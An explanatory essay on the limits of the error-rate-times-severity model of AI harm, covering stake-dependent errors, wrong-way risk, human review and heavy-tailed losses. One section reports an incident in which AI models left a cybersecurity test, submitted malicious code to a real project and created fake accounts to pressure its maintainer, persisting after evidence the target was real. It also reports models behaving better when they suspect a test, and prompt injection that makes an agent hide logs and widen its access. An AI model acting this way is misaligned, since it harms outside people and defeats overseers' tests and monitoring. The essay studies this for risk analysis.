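# When Error Rate Times Consequence Fails to Measure AI Harm

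## The formula and what it assumes

A common way to judge the danger of an AI system is to multiply how often it errs by how much an error costs. Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent, meaning a program that takes actions such as making payments, handle refunds without a person approving each one. In a month the agent takes 10,000 actions. It gets 0.1% of them wrong, and each wrong refund loses the shop $50. Ten errors at $50 make an expected harm of $500. The general form of this calculation, the product model, is:

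expected harm = number of actions × error rate × average severity

The error rate is the share of actions in which the system does something wrong. Severity is how much harm an error does. Expected harm is the average found by multiplying the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The full list of possible harms with their probabilities is the distribution, and the expectation is one number calculated from it. If the refund agent's errors are independent, meaning that one error doesn't change the chance of another, the agent will make between 4 and 16 errors in about 96% of months, losing between $200 and $800. The average loss over many such months will be $500.

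Even engineers sometimes misunderstand the word "severity". Yellman (2000), in *The Three Facets of Risk*, pointed out that people often take it to mean the greatest loss an event could cause, which can make a risk estimate far too pessimistic or far too optimistic. If the largest refund the agent could issue were $5,000, that reading would raise the shop's estimate from $500 to $50,000.

### Where the formula appears

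Textbooks teach probability multiplied by consequences as a definition of risk. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, from an engineering course, presents it as an often-used version before introducing a more general one. Law and technical standards are vaguer about how the two are combined. The European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) defines risk as the "combination" of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many international product safety standards, uses almost the same wording. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adopts the Guide's definition for AI.

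Neither definition mentions multiplication. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) describes expected harm as the most straightforward reading of "combination". Expected harm is the probability of each event multiplied by its severity, summed over all events. The paper also finds that EU lawmakers and the Commission have published no method for the calculation. It discusses other readings, including one that considers severity first, so the Act permits the product model but does not require it.

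Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, give a more exact version of the formula. They borrow it from banking, where the expected loss on a loan is the chance of default, times the share lost on default, times the amount owed. For AI agents, they multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its blast radius, which is how many records, accounts, people or systems one action can affect.

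Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, present a product as a theorem about the expected loss per decision:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H|F,A) × E[S|H]

E stands for an expected value, P for a probability, and the vertical bar for "given". F is a failure of the system, H is harm, S is severity, and A is the level of automation, from 0 when a person decides everything to 1 when the system does. The middle factor, which the shop's sum lacked, is the probability that a failure leads to harm, and it depends on the people and checks that could prevent that harm.

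Srivastava and Sah assume that harm occurs only when a failure gets through to execution, and that the level of automation does not change the probability of failure. In the proof, expected loss is the chance of harm times the average loss when harm occurs. Since harm requires a failure, the chance of harm is the chance of a failure times the chance that a failure becomes harm.

Both assumptions can be false. Srivastava and Sah themselves note that firms may test a highly automated system more thoroughly, and that such a system may also handle more decisions and so encounter more unusual cases. Either would make the failure rate depend on the level of automation. The other assumption leaves out the harm a system does while working as intended. If the shop's refund policy is unfair, an agent that follows it perfectly has an error rate of zero and still does harm. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026),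 a framework for evaluating deployed AI systems, therefore counts harm from intended behavior and from misuse separately. It also ties every factor to one system as deployed, so there is no need to assume that the failure rate is independent of automation.

An invented example in the same paper shows why the middle factor, the share of failures that do harm, matters. An agent fails in 4% of sessions, 80% of the failures do harm, and the average harm is 60 units, so the expected loss is 0.04 × 0.80 × 60 = 1.92 units per session. The operator then adds a check outside the model, and only 1% of failures do harm. The remaining harms are somewhat larger, averaging 70 units, but the expected loss falls to 0.04 × 0.01 × 70 = 0.028 units per session. The error rate is still 4%, so it does not reflect the improvement.

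The formula is much less useful for inferring the probability of failure from a known loss. Srivastava and Sah try this with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, after a faulty software deployment. They set $440 million equal to P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million and infer that the deployment had about a 98% chance of failing. This does not follow, because the formula gives an average over all possible outcomes and $440 million was the loss from just one. A deployment with a 1% chance of failure could have led to the same loss. They also use $500 million, their estimate of the most the firm could lose, as the severity, which is the misreading Yellman described.

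### Why Kaplan and Garrick preferred a list

The best-known objection to the product comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), who called "probability times consequence" misleading in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* and proposed "probability and consequence" instead. On their account, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. Each scenario forms a triplet with its likelihood and damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets.

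They gave two reasons. With a single scenario, multiplying equates an unlikely disaster with a likely nuisance, which are "clearly not the same thing at all". With many scenarios, the product gives the average damage and discards the rest of the distribution. For example, over 10,000 actions, the refund agent has the same expected harm as an agent that errs only once in ten million actions but loses $500,000 when it does.

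| Loss over 10,000 actions | Refund agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Any loss at all | 99.995% | 0.1% |
| $500 or more | about 54% | 0.1% |
| $2,000 or more | less than one in a billion | 0.1% |
| $100,000 or more | less than one in a billion | 0.1% |
| Expected harm | $500 | $500 |

Kaplan and Garrick call the graph of a column of this table a risk curve. It shows the probability of suffering at least a given amount of damage. They treat the whole curve as the risk, and its mean as only one fact about it. One curve is still not enough because nobody knows the true frequencies exactly, so they would draw a family of curves to express that uncertainty. They would also add an entry to the list, with its own probability, for scenarios that nobody has thought of yet. Kaplan (1997) later wrote more bluntly in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that risk is not a number, a curve or a vector, because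 none of these is big enough in general.

People have to choose between options, and a single number can rank them even when their risk curves cross. Kaplan and Garrick showed how to get one by scoring how bad each level of damage is and averaging the scores, but they urged caution because averaging loses so much information. They also held that no risk is acceptable in isolation, so the shop has to ask what the agent saves, what a human clerk would get wrong, and what a safer agent would cost.

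### Errors per action and errors per run

An error rate such as 0.1% means little without its denominator. A run is a stretch of work made up of many actions, and the share of runs that contain an error differs from the share of actions that are errors. If each action goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, all n actions in a run go right with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

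For the refund agent, with p at 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 10 actions, 9.5% over 100, 63% over 1,000 and 99.995% over 10,000. It grows almost in proportion to n at first, then flattens because it cannot exceed 100%. Doubling the number of actions from 100 to 200 raises the chance from 9.5% to 18.1%, slightly less than double. An extra action raises the chance only if it is the first to fail, so it adds p(1 − p)^n, which shrinks as n grows. Nagaraj and Lee are therefore mistaken when they write that, for a small rate, doubling the number of steps raises the chance "super-linearly", meaning more than twofold. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives the same formula for a team of n agents and correctly states that the chance of a failure is never more than n times p.

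Small error rates per step become large error rates over long runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that a system that gets 99% of its steps right has less than an even chance of completing a run of 69 or more steps without an error. The paper treats this only as a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and dependence between steps can make the true chance much higher or lower.

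Mixing units gives wrong answers even when every input is correct, so an error rate per run must be multiplied by a severity per run. Suppose each refund action has a 0.1% chance of error and each error costs $50. The expected cost of a run of 1,000 actions is 1,000 × 0.1% × $50 = $50. About 63% of runs contain at least one error, but multiplying 63% by $50 gives only about $32 per run. This is too low because many of those runs contain more than one error, which brings their average cost to about $79.

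The choice of unit can also matter in law. Gasiola and colleagues observe that the chance of harm from one interaction with an AI system is usually low, while the chance that some interaction causes harm during a year is far higher. A company that assesses its own product therefore has a reason to prefer the per-interaction figure. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of maneuver "risk hacking".

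### What has to be true

For the shop's $500 to be a sound guide, five things have to hold.

The error rate and the severity must be unrelated if severity is averaged over all actions rather than over errors alone. The error rate times the average severity of actual errors always gives the right expected harm per action. But analysts often lack a record of those errors, so they use the average stake across all actions and assume that errors are equally likely on large and small refunds. Nagaraj and Lee warn that multiplying separately estimated averages treats the factors as independent. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026), which offers a risk formula for AI agents, makes this assumption and leaves the links between its factors to future work.

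The formula assumes that someone can estimate the average severity of an error. A few hundred past errors are enough if all errors cost about $50. But if one error in 1,000 costs $500,000 and the rest cost about $50, the true average is about $550, and a sample of 100 errors has roughly a 90% chance of including none of the $500,000 errors.

The formula assumes that the error rate found in testing will hold in use. Customers may ask for things the testers never tried, and some will be trying to cheat. Nagaraj and Lee stress that harmful actions by agents are rare, that their frequency changes over time, and that an attacker works to make any historical estimate obsolete.

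The formula assumes that harms add up, so that two errors do twice the damage of one. A hundred wrong refunds in an afternoon would then do a hundred times the damage of one, but they might do more if they emptied the account from which the shop pays its suppliers. The errors need not be independent because, as Srivastava notes, expected losses sum whether or not the losses occur together, provided none is counted twice.

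Finally, the formula assumes that the activity continues after a loss. An average over many months is useful only to someone who will keep operating for that long. Knight Capital lost nearly all of its capital in 45 minutes and another company acquired it, so the firm could not earn the money back over later trading days.

Much ordinary work meets all five conditions well enough. Misfiled documents, duplicate invoices and small wrong refunds are numerous, cost little each, are independent or nearly so, and are easy to correct. For these errors, the product model gives the right average, and the actual total stays close to it. Over 10,000 actions, the refund agent's loss typically differs from its mean by about $158, or 32%. Over a million actions, the mean rises to $50,000, but the typical deviation is only about $1,600, or 3%. The shop can set the money aside in advance, as a bank does for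 bad loans, and would gain nothing by spending more to plan for worst cases. It can also use the model to decide which safeguards to buy. A monthly check that costs $300 and halves the errors isn't worth buying, because it saves only $250.

### Three complaints

Critics of the product model can mean quite different things, and an argument for one complaint is often no argument for another.

One complaint is that multiplying error rate by consequence gives the wrong average. If the agent errs most often on its largest refunds, and the analyst has used the average refund, the true expected harm is above $500. Anyone who believes in judging by expected harm should accept this complaint, since it only corrects the calculation.

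Another problem is that the average is right in principle but nobody can estimate it. The second agent, with one error in ten million actions, will make no mistakes in 99.9% of months. If its true error rate were ten times higher, it would still make none in 99% of them. After a month without errors, the owner has almost no way to tell whether the expected harm is $500 or $5,000. Gasiola and colleagues point out that many of the most consequential events are so rare or so far in the future that no record of them exists.

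The last complaint is that expected harm should not settle the decision even when the figure is correct. Suppose the shop knew that both agents had an expected harm of $500, and that losing $500,000 would close it. It could reasonably take the first agent and refuse the second. Kaplan and Garrick's objection is mostly of this kind, as is Srivastava's statement that a small expected value does not make a prohibited or irreversible harm acceptable. Of the three complaints, only this one is about expected value as a standard, and it needs its own argument, because faulty multiplication and missing data are reasons to get a better average but do not show that the average is the wrong thing to want.

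## When errors are likelier where more is at stake

If the refund agent errs most often on its largest refunds, the product model puts its expected harm too low. A standard identity in probability shows how large the gap is. Let p be the chance that a system errs on a given task, and let C be the task's stake, meaning the harm an error on it would do. Both vary from task to task, and the expected harm per task is

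E[pC] = E[p]E[C] + Cov(p, C)

The last term, the covariance, measures whether p and C move together. It is calculated by multiplying p's difference from its average by C's difference from its average on each task, then averaging the results over all tasks. The covariance is positive if errors are more likely on tasks with large stakes, negative if they are less likely there, and zero if the error rate is the same whatever the stakes. The product model keeps E[p]E[C] and drops the covariance.

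The dropped term can be much larger than the one that remains. Take a system that mostly does routine work but occasionally handles something important:

| Kind of task | Share of tasks | Stake | Error rate | Contribution to expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 99% | 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| Large | 1% | 1,000 | 5% | 0.500 |
| All tasks | 100% | 10.99 on average | 0.149% on average | 0.501 |

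The product of the averages is 0.149% × 10.99, or about 0.016. The true expected harm is about 0.50, roughly 31 times larger. The difference between the two is the covariance, 0.485.

Large tasks account for a third of this system's errors and 99.8% of its harm, so an operator who watches only the overall error rate may choose the wrong improvement. Halving the errors on routine tasks cuts the overall error rate by a third but expected harm by only 0.1%, while halving those on large tasks cuts the error rate by a sixth and expected harm by about half.

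The gap depends on how much error rates and stakes vary, as well as on how closely they are linked. The true expected harm divided by the product equals

1 + r × (SD of p ÷ mean of p) × (SD of C ÷ mean of C)

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread, and r is the correlation between p and C, which runs from −1 to 1. In the example, the error rate's spread is 3.3 times its mean and the stake's spread is 9.0 times its mean. The correlation is exactly 1 because there are only two kinds of task. If it were only 0.1, with the same spreads, the true figure would still be about four times the product. A weak link is therefore enough to spoil the estimate when stakes vary widely, as they do for an agent that can reach a company's email, code and bank account.

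The operator can get the right average by calculating expected harm separately for routine and large tasks and adding the results, as the table does. The operator can also use the average severity of actual errors, which is 336 in the example, instead of the average stake of 10.99. Srivastava and Sah's formula avoids this mistake because its severity is an average over cases in which harm occurred.

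Both corrections need data on large tasks. A random test of 1,000 tasks would include about ten large ones and have a 61% chance of finding no errors on them. A test of 1,000 large tasks would find about 50 errors, so it is worth testing large tasks far more often than they come up in use.

### Why large tasks may go wrong more often

Important cases are often unusual. Developers have plenty of examples of a $50 refund for a damaged parcel. A $5,000 refund is more likely to involve a cancelled contract, a disputed delivery or a customer with special terms, and the agent may have seen few cases like it. Banks face a similar problem with their models. Nagaraj and Lee contrast ordinary validation, which checks whether a model is accurate on average, with stress testing, which checks what happens under severe conditions the bank hasn't met recently.

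This link between size and difficulty is only a tendency. A large invoice with a signed contract behind it may be easier to process than a crumpled taxi receipt. The operator has to measure error rates at different stakes to know whether errors become more or less common as the stakes rise.

Attackers make the link between errors and stakes much more reliable, because they look for inputs that make the system fail and for profitable targets. A recession may ruin a bank's loans, but the loans that default aren't selected to do the bank the most harm. Nagaraj and Lee therefore model the attacker as maximizing harm minus the cost of the attack, which means the attack to plan for may not be the most extreme one. When they simulated a moderate attack on several weaknesses at once, harm exceeded every limit they had set, reaching 1.5 to 2.3 times the limit.

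A few attacks can raise expected harm a lot without raising the error rate much. Suppose attacks make up one task in 1,000 in the example above, always target tasks with a stake of 1,000, and succeed half the time. The overall error rate rises by a third, from 0.149% to about 0.199%, while expected harm doubles from 0.50 to 1.00.

The people who use a system can also strengthen the link between errors and stakes. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too readily and check it too little. Srivastava and Sah cite earlier work by Parasuraman, Sheridan and others that documented this bias in aviation, medicine and process control. With AI agents, a clerk who has approved 2,000 correct refunds in a row may barely read the next one. Much depends on how quickly checking declines as errors become rarer, and results from cockpits may not carry over to people who approve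 an AI agent's actions.

Less checking creates a covariance when the checking had been concentrated on large refunds, because the error rate then rises most where the stakes are highest. If the clerk instead skips half of all reviews regardless of refund size, more errors get through in every size class, but this does not by itself create a covariance, and the shop can measure the new error rate.

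This pattern also appears when people delegate bigger tasks to an AI because it has a good record on small ones. Say the refund agent has handled 10,000 refunds a month at $50 each with an error rate of 0.1%, and the shop now lets it handle $5,000 refunds too. Of the 10,000 monthly refunds, 1% are now for $5,000, and the agent gets 2% of these larger refunds wrong. The overall error rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.119%. Multiplying that rate by the new average refund of $99.50 and by 10,000 refunds gives an expected harm of about $1,180 a month, but the true figure is about $10,500.

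### Wrong-way risk

Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, show how a single attack can raise the probability, severity and blast radius in their formula at once. They begin with one agent, though much of their work concerns fleets of agents that share a model and the need to prevent irreversible actions.

Severity, in their account, is the size of the damage times the share that nobody recovers. The share recovered is the chance of detecting the error in time times the chance of then repairing it. For instance, if staff notice 90% of wrong $1,000 transfers in time and can reverse 80% of those, they recover 72% of the money on average, and the severity is $280 per transfer. The blast radius should include everything the agent could reach under attack, because an attacker can use permissions that the agent holds but never uses in ordinary work.

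Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a customer's message, which is called prompt injection. The instructions make the agent more likely to take a harmful action. They may also lead it to suppress the logs staff would use to detect the harm, and to gain access to more accounts. Probability, severity and blast radius all increase together. Nagaraj and Lee call this wrong-way risk, a banking term for when a trading partner owes more just as it becomes less able to pay.

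They simulated 500,000 customer sessions, each with 12 steps at which the agent could do harm. An attack hit 3% of the sessions and changed the settings as follows:

| Setting | Ordinary session | Attacked session |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful financial action at each step | 0.4% | 18% |
| Share of damage recovered | 85% | 25% |
| Blast radius, relative to normal | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Over 12 steps, the chance of at least one harmful financial action rises from about 5% to 91%. The share of damage that nobody recovers rises from 15% to 75%. An attack also greatly increased the chance of irreversible transfers, which were typically about $80,000.

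Multiplying the average of each factor gave an expected loss of $838 per session. The true expected loss was $1,775, or 2.1 times as much. One session in 1,000 lost more than $373,084, or 210 times the true expected loss. Attacks occurred in only 3% of all sessions but caused 98% of the worst 1%. An attacked session therefore had about a one-in-three chance of being among the worst 1%, compared with about one in 5,000 for an ordinary session.

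Nagaraj and Lee say that their parameters are illustrative. They also built the link between the factors into the simulation, so the results show how much damage such a link would do if it existed. A real agent's factor could be far from 2.1. The mechanism is still plausible, because an attacker who has taken over an agent would want to delay detection and extend the agent's reach.

The 2.1 reflects an error in the average, which an analyst can correct by treating attacked and ordinary sessions separately. That correction would not remove the 210, which compares an extreme loss with the correct average. Someone who accepts $1,775 as the expected loss still has to decide what to do about sessions that lose $373,000.

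### Whether a model takes more care when the harm is real

A careful clerk slows down before sending a large payment. If AI models did the same, their error rate would fall as the stakes rose, and the covariance could be negative without any outside check. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, provides some evidence on whether models do this.

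In July 2026, AISI asked several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, to solve a cybersecurity challenge with internet access on and some safety filters off. In the worst case, Mythos 5 went outside the challenge and targeted a real software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

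Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* counted ten such runs out of 122 for all the models together.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated, so it might have stopped if it had known they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. They restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code and edited the summary it was using as a record of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

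After about four such edits, Mythos 5 would usually answer, if asked directly, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But it still attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 edits in place. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

In this setting, evidence that the harm was real did not lower the error rate, so the result does not support the hope that a model's own caution will make the covariance negative. It also does not show a positive covariance, which would require the model to attack more often as the evidence of harm grew. The replay began after Mythos 5 had planned its attack, so it tested whether the model would stop, and a model might be more careful about starting. All the tests also involved cybersecurity challenges, where breaking into systems is part of the task.

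Other models behaved similarly in the replay. Six of the seven tested often continued an attack that they said, when asked, would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and two models never did.

The models also differed in why they held back. Five of them mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5 and two others mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. If a model holds back because of obstacles, its error rate depends on how easy the harmful action is, and a very damaging action can be very easy.

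Anthropic's newer models attacked less often in these scenarios, but they were also more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behavior and how much from recognizing the test. This is a serious problem for estimating expected harm, because a model that has recognized the test may make fewer errors than it would in real work. In separate incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

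### When extra care makes the product too high

Operators can require a person to confirm important actions, which can make the covariance negative without relying on the model's caution. Srivastava and Sah show that, if an error does harm exactly when someone or something acts on it, the chance that an error does harm equals the chance that it is acted on. Designers can lower that chance where the stakes are highest, for example by requiring a doctor to confirm a treatment or by sending borderline moderation decisions to a human. Banks already take a similar approach. US supervisory guidance, as Nagaraj and Lee describe it, calls for closer scrutiny of models that drive large, irreversible decisions than of models whose advice people can easily override.

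Suppose the operator in the first example adds a check on large tasks only. If the error rate now counts only the errors that get past the check, the results are as follows:

| Share of large-task errors caught | Remaining error rate on large tasks | Product of averages | True expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.016 | 0.501 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.011 | 0.051 |
| 98% | 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.011 |
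| 99% | 0.05% | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| 99.9% | 0.005% | 0.011 | 0.0015 |

A check that catches 90% of errors on large tasks cuts expected harm by about 90%. But large tasks still go wrong five times as often as routine ones, so the covariance stays positive and the product of average error rate and average consequence understates the harm. If the check catches 98%, the two error rates are equal and the product is exactly right. Above that, the covariance is negative and the product overstates the harm, by a factor of about seven at 99.9%.

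Overstating harm may lead the operator to turn down a system that is safer than the alternative. The product of error rate and consequence also understates the benefit of the check. Catching 99% of large-task errors reduces the true expected harm by about 99%, but reduces the product by only a third.

Srivastava and Sah's advice on budgets can go wrong in the same way. They recommend dividing money between preventing errors and stopping errors from doing harm so that the last dollar spent on each buys the same reduction in expected loss. But they treat severity as fixed. A check on large tasks stops the most severe errors, so it lowers the average severity of those that remain. In the example, a check that stops 99% of errors on large tasks reduces the average from 336 to about 6.

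The benefit lasts only as long as the check keeps working. If reviewers grow complacent and their catch rate falls from 99% to 90%, expected harm rises more than eightfold, but the overall error rate rises by less than 5%, from about 0.100% to 0.104%, which few operators would notice.

Reviewers can also run out of time. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, reviewers examine the most conspicuous actions first and block 90% of the harmful ones they examine, but they cover a smaller share when many actions need attention at once. An attacker could exploit this by flooding them with suspicious requests, or avoid the check by splitting a $5,000 refund into a hundred refunds of $50. A shop that relies on confirmation should therefore occasionally plant wrong large refunds among the real ones and record how many its reviewers catch.

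## When a few disasters make up most of the harm

Separating large tasks from routine ones corrects the product model only if someone can estimate the average severity of errors in each group. That is hard when harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme losses are common enough to dominate the average.

### The Pareto distribution

The usual model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest possible loss, the chance that a loss X is greater than x is

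P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

for any x of at least m. The exponent a controls how fast large losses become rare, and a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. When a is 2, losses above $10,000 are 100 times rarer than losses above $1,000. When a is 1.1, they are only about 13 times rarer.

The mean loss is am/(a − 1) if a is above 1, and infinite otherwise. Sorting the losses into bands, from m to 10m, from 10m to 100m, and so on, shows why. Losses in each band are ten times larger than in the band before but 10^a times rarer, so each band adds 10/10^a times as much to the mean as the one before. With a = 2, each band adds a tenth as much as the last, and the total quickly approaches 2m. With a = 1.1, each band adds 79% as much, and the total slowly approaches 11m. With a = 1, every band adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit.

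The exponent also determines how much of the harm comes from the worst losses. The largest fraction q of losses makes up a share q^(1 − 1/a) of the total:

| Exponent a | Mean loss | Share of total from the largest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5m | 5% |
| 2 | 2m | 10% |
| 1.5 | 3m | 22% |
| 1.1 | 11m | 66% |

Suppose the refund agent's errors cost at least $50 each and follow a Pareto distribution with a = 1.1. Half of them cost less than $94, but the average is $550. The worst 1%, which cost more than about $3,300 each, cause 66% of the harm. Only one error in 2,000 costs more than $50,000, yet those errors cause half of the harm.

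### Why the average of past losses is usually too low

Most samples of past losses are too small to include the disasters, so their average falls below the true mean. Among 100 of the refund agent's errors, the largest will typically cost about $4,600. Larger errors, which such a sample misses, account for 64% of the expected harm. The sample's average is typically about $245, less than half the true mean of $550. About nine in ten samples of this size have an average below the true mean. The rest overshoot it, sometimes enormously, because they include a disaster.

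More data helps very slowly. The typical average rises to about $350 with 10,000 errors and to about $420 with a million.

The shop could instead estimate the exponent and calculate the mean from it. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) describes the standard method, the Hill estimator, which divides each loss above a threshold by that threshold, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes the reciprocal of the average. With 100 errors and a true exponent of 1.1, a typical 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.88 to 1.32. The mean would be $206 at the upper end of that interval and infinite at the lower end.

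### Measured tails

Researchers have measured exponents for cyber losses and nuclear accidents, which resemble AI harm in different ways. Cyber losses involve the same computers and accounts that AI agents use, and nuclear accidents come from a complex technology with many layers of safeguards.

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) counts the personal identities stolen in each data breach. *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019) uses losses in money, and Chen and Wang report the resulting exponents. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) uses insurance claims to count the organizations hit by the same cyber event. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) estimates the cost of nuclear accidents, counting each death as $6 million.

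| Source | Data | Method | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | 956 breaches, 2000–2008, mostly in the US | Maximum likelihood, above about 70,000 victims | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| Eling and Wirfs | Cyber losses from a database of operational losses | Fit to losses above a high threshold | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Henderson and colleagues | Over 150 events with several victims, 2020–2024 | Maximum likelihood | 0.74 |
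| Wheatley and colleagues | 59 accidents after 1980 costing over $20 million | Pareto fit | About 0.55 |

All four exponents are below 1, which, if taken literally, means the average loss is infinite. Banks' operational losses, from causes such as fraud and system failures, seem to have similar exponents. Chen and Wang cite values between 0.7 and 1.2 for eight lines of business, six of them below 1.

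Larger and newer data sets also point to very heavy tails in cyber losses. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, analyzed three databases and found an infinite mean in most cases. The tail had grown heavier over time for malicious events, but not for negligent ones such as accidental disclosures. If AI incidents follow the same pattern, losses from attacks on agents will have a heavier tail than losses from the agents' own mistakes.

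The exact exponents are open to doubt. A lognormal distribution can look much like a power law such as the Pareto over the range of the data, yet its mean is always finite. Henderson and colleagues found a power law plausible, but the lognormal fitted slightly better on average, though not by enough to decide between them. Eling and colleagues mention a study based on insurance prices in which a distribution without a heavy tail did best. The records are also incomplete. In the largest of Eling and colleagues' three databases, only 5,789 of about 111,000 incidents had a usable figure for financial loss. If companies disclose large losses more often than small ones, the tail will look heavier than it is.

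Even a correct power law gives very uncertain forecasts. Henderson and colleagues estimated how often to expect an event 100 times larger than the largest in their data, the 2023 MOVEit breach, which spread through a file-transfer program. They refit the curve to 10,000 resampled versions of the data and got an average of one every 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years.

A falling error rate can hide a worsening tail, as it did in nuclear power. Accidents per reactor became less frequent from the 1970s onward, and the median cost of an accident fell by more than two-thirds after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. But the tail of the cost distribution became much heavier. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174 accidents that Wheatley and colleagues recorded since 1946. They suggest that safety measures may suppress small accidents but lead to occasional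 larger ones. They also raise the less worrying possibility that plants began to report more small accidents, which would explain part of the change by lowering the median without making anything more dangerous.

### How severe AI incidents are

Evidence about AI incidents is much thinner, and none of the work below gives an exponent for what they cost.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, describe a trend similar to the nuclear one. From 2023 to 2025, an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year while an index of AI use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. But the largest losses appeared to grow, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions, but they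 forecast that agent losses "could become heavy-tailed" if little is done about extreme risks.

Databases of AI incidents mostly record severity as a rating. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyzes about 1,500 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates harms from 1 to 5. A 5 is worse than a 4, but the scale does not define how much worse, so nobody can add up the ratings or calculate what share of the harm the worst incidents caused. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), another paper on insurance, uses cyber and software losses to check that its severity scale covers a plausible range, but does not estimate how often real agents would cause insurance claims.

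A test of language models gives better evidence that models with the same error rate can differ in how severe their errors are. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, asked 21 models with downloadable weights 10,000 questions each and scored the answers from 0, for correct, to 4, for confident fabrication. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors on 58.6% of the questions. But in the upper part of the scale, errors became about 4.5 times rarer with each extra point of severity for DeepSeek, and about 13 times rarer for Ministral.

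The scale stops at 4, so the test cannot show whether real losses have a Pareto tail. A pure power law was not the best fit for any of the models. Wang also predicted the number of serious errors on hard questions from the errors on easy ones, but the prediction was too low for 17 of the 21 models. This suggests that counting small mistakes may be a poor way to estimate the risk of disasters.

Expert opinion is the main source on catastrophic AI harm because there are so few measurements. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in a Delphi study, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. For each AI risk they knew about, from a list of 24, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of severity. The top level, "catastrophic", meant harm such as more than a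 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

The experts' average probability of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if organizations and governments took no new measures. It was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and fell to 12% with cost-effective precautions.

If those probabilities are right and the losses are financial, catastrophes make up most of the expected harm. A 10% chance of losing $100 billion adds $10 billion to the expected loss. The next level down stops at $10 billion, so all the lower levels together could add at most $9 billion. The top level also includes losses above $10 trillion, and a 10% chance of losing $10 trillion would add $1 trillion. The expected loss is therefore uncertain by a factor of 100, even if every probability in the survey is right.

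Saeri and colleagues make clear that the probabilities are only opinions. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The experts also disagreed most about the probability of a catastrophe, which matters most to the expected harm.

### Whether a heavy tail defeats cost-benefit analysis

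An infinite expected harm makes the product model useless for comparing options. Halving the refund agent's error rate would leave its expected harm infinite, so the calculation could not show that the change helped. An agent that errs once a year would have the same expected harm as one that errs every minute. Chen and Wang give the classic example of an infinite mean, the St Petersburg paradox. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The average prize is infinite, but few people would pay more than $20 to play.

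Insurers would face this problem in practice. They normally rely on many small premiums to cover a few large claims. Trout and colleagues explain that with a heavy enough tail, one loss can exceed everything else in the portfolio, and each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premiums.

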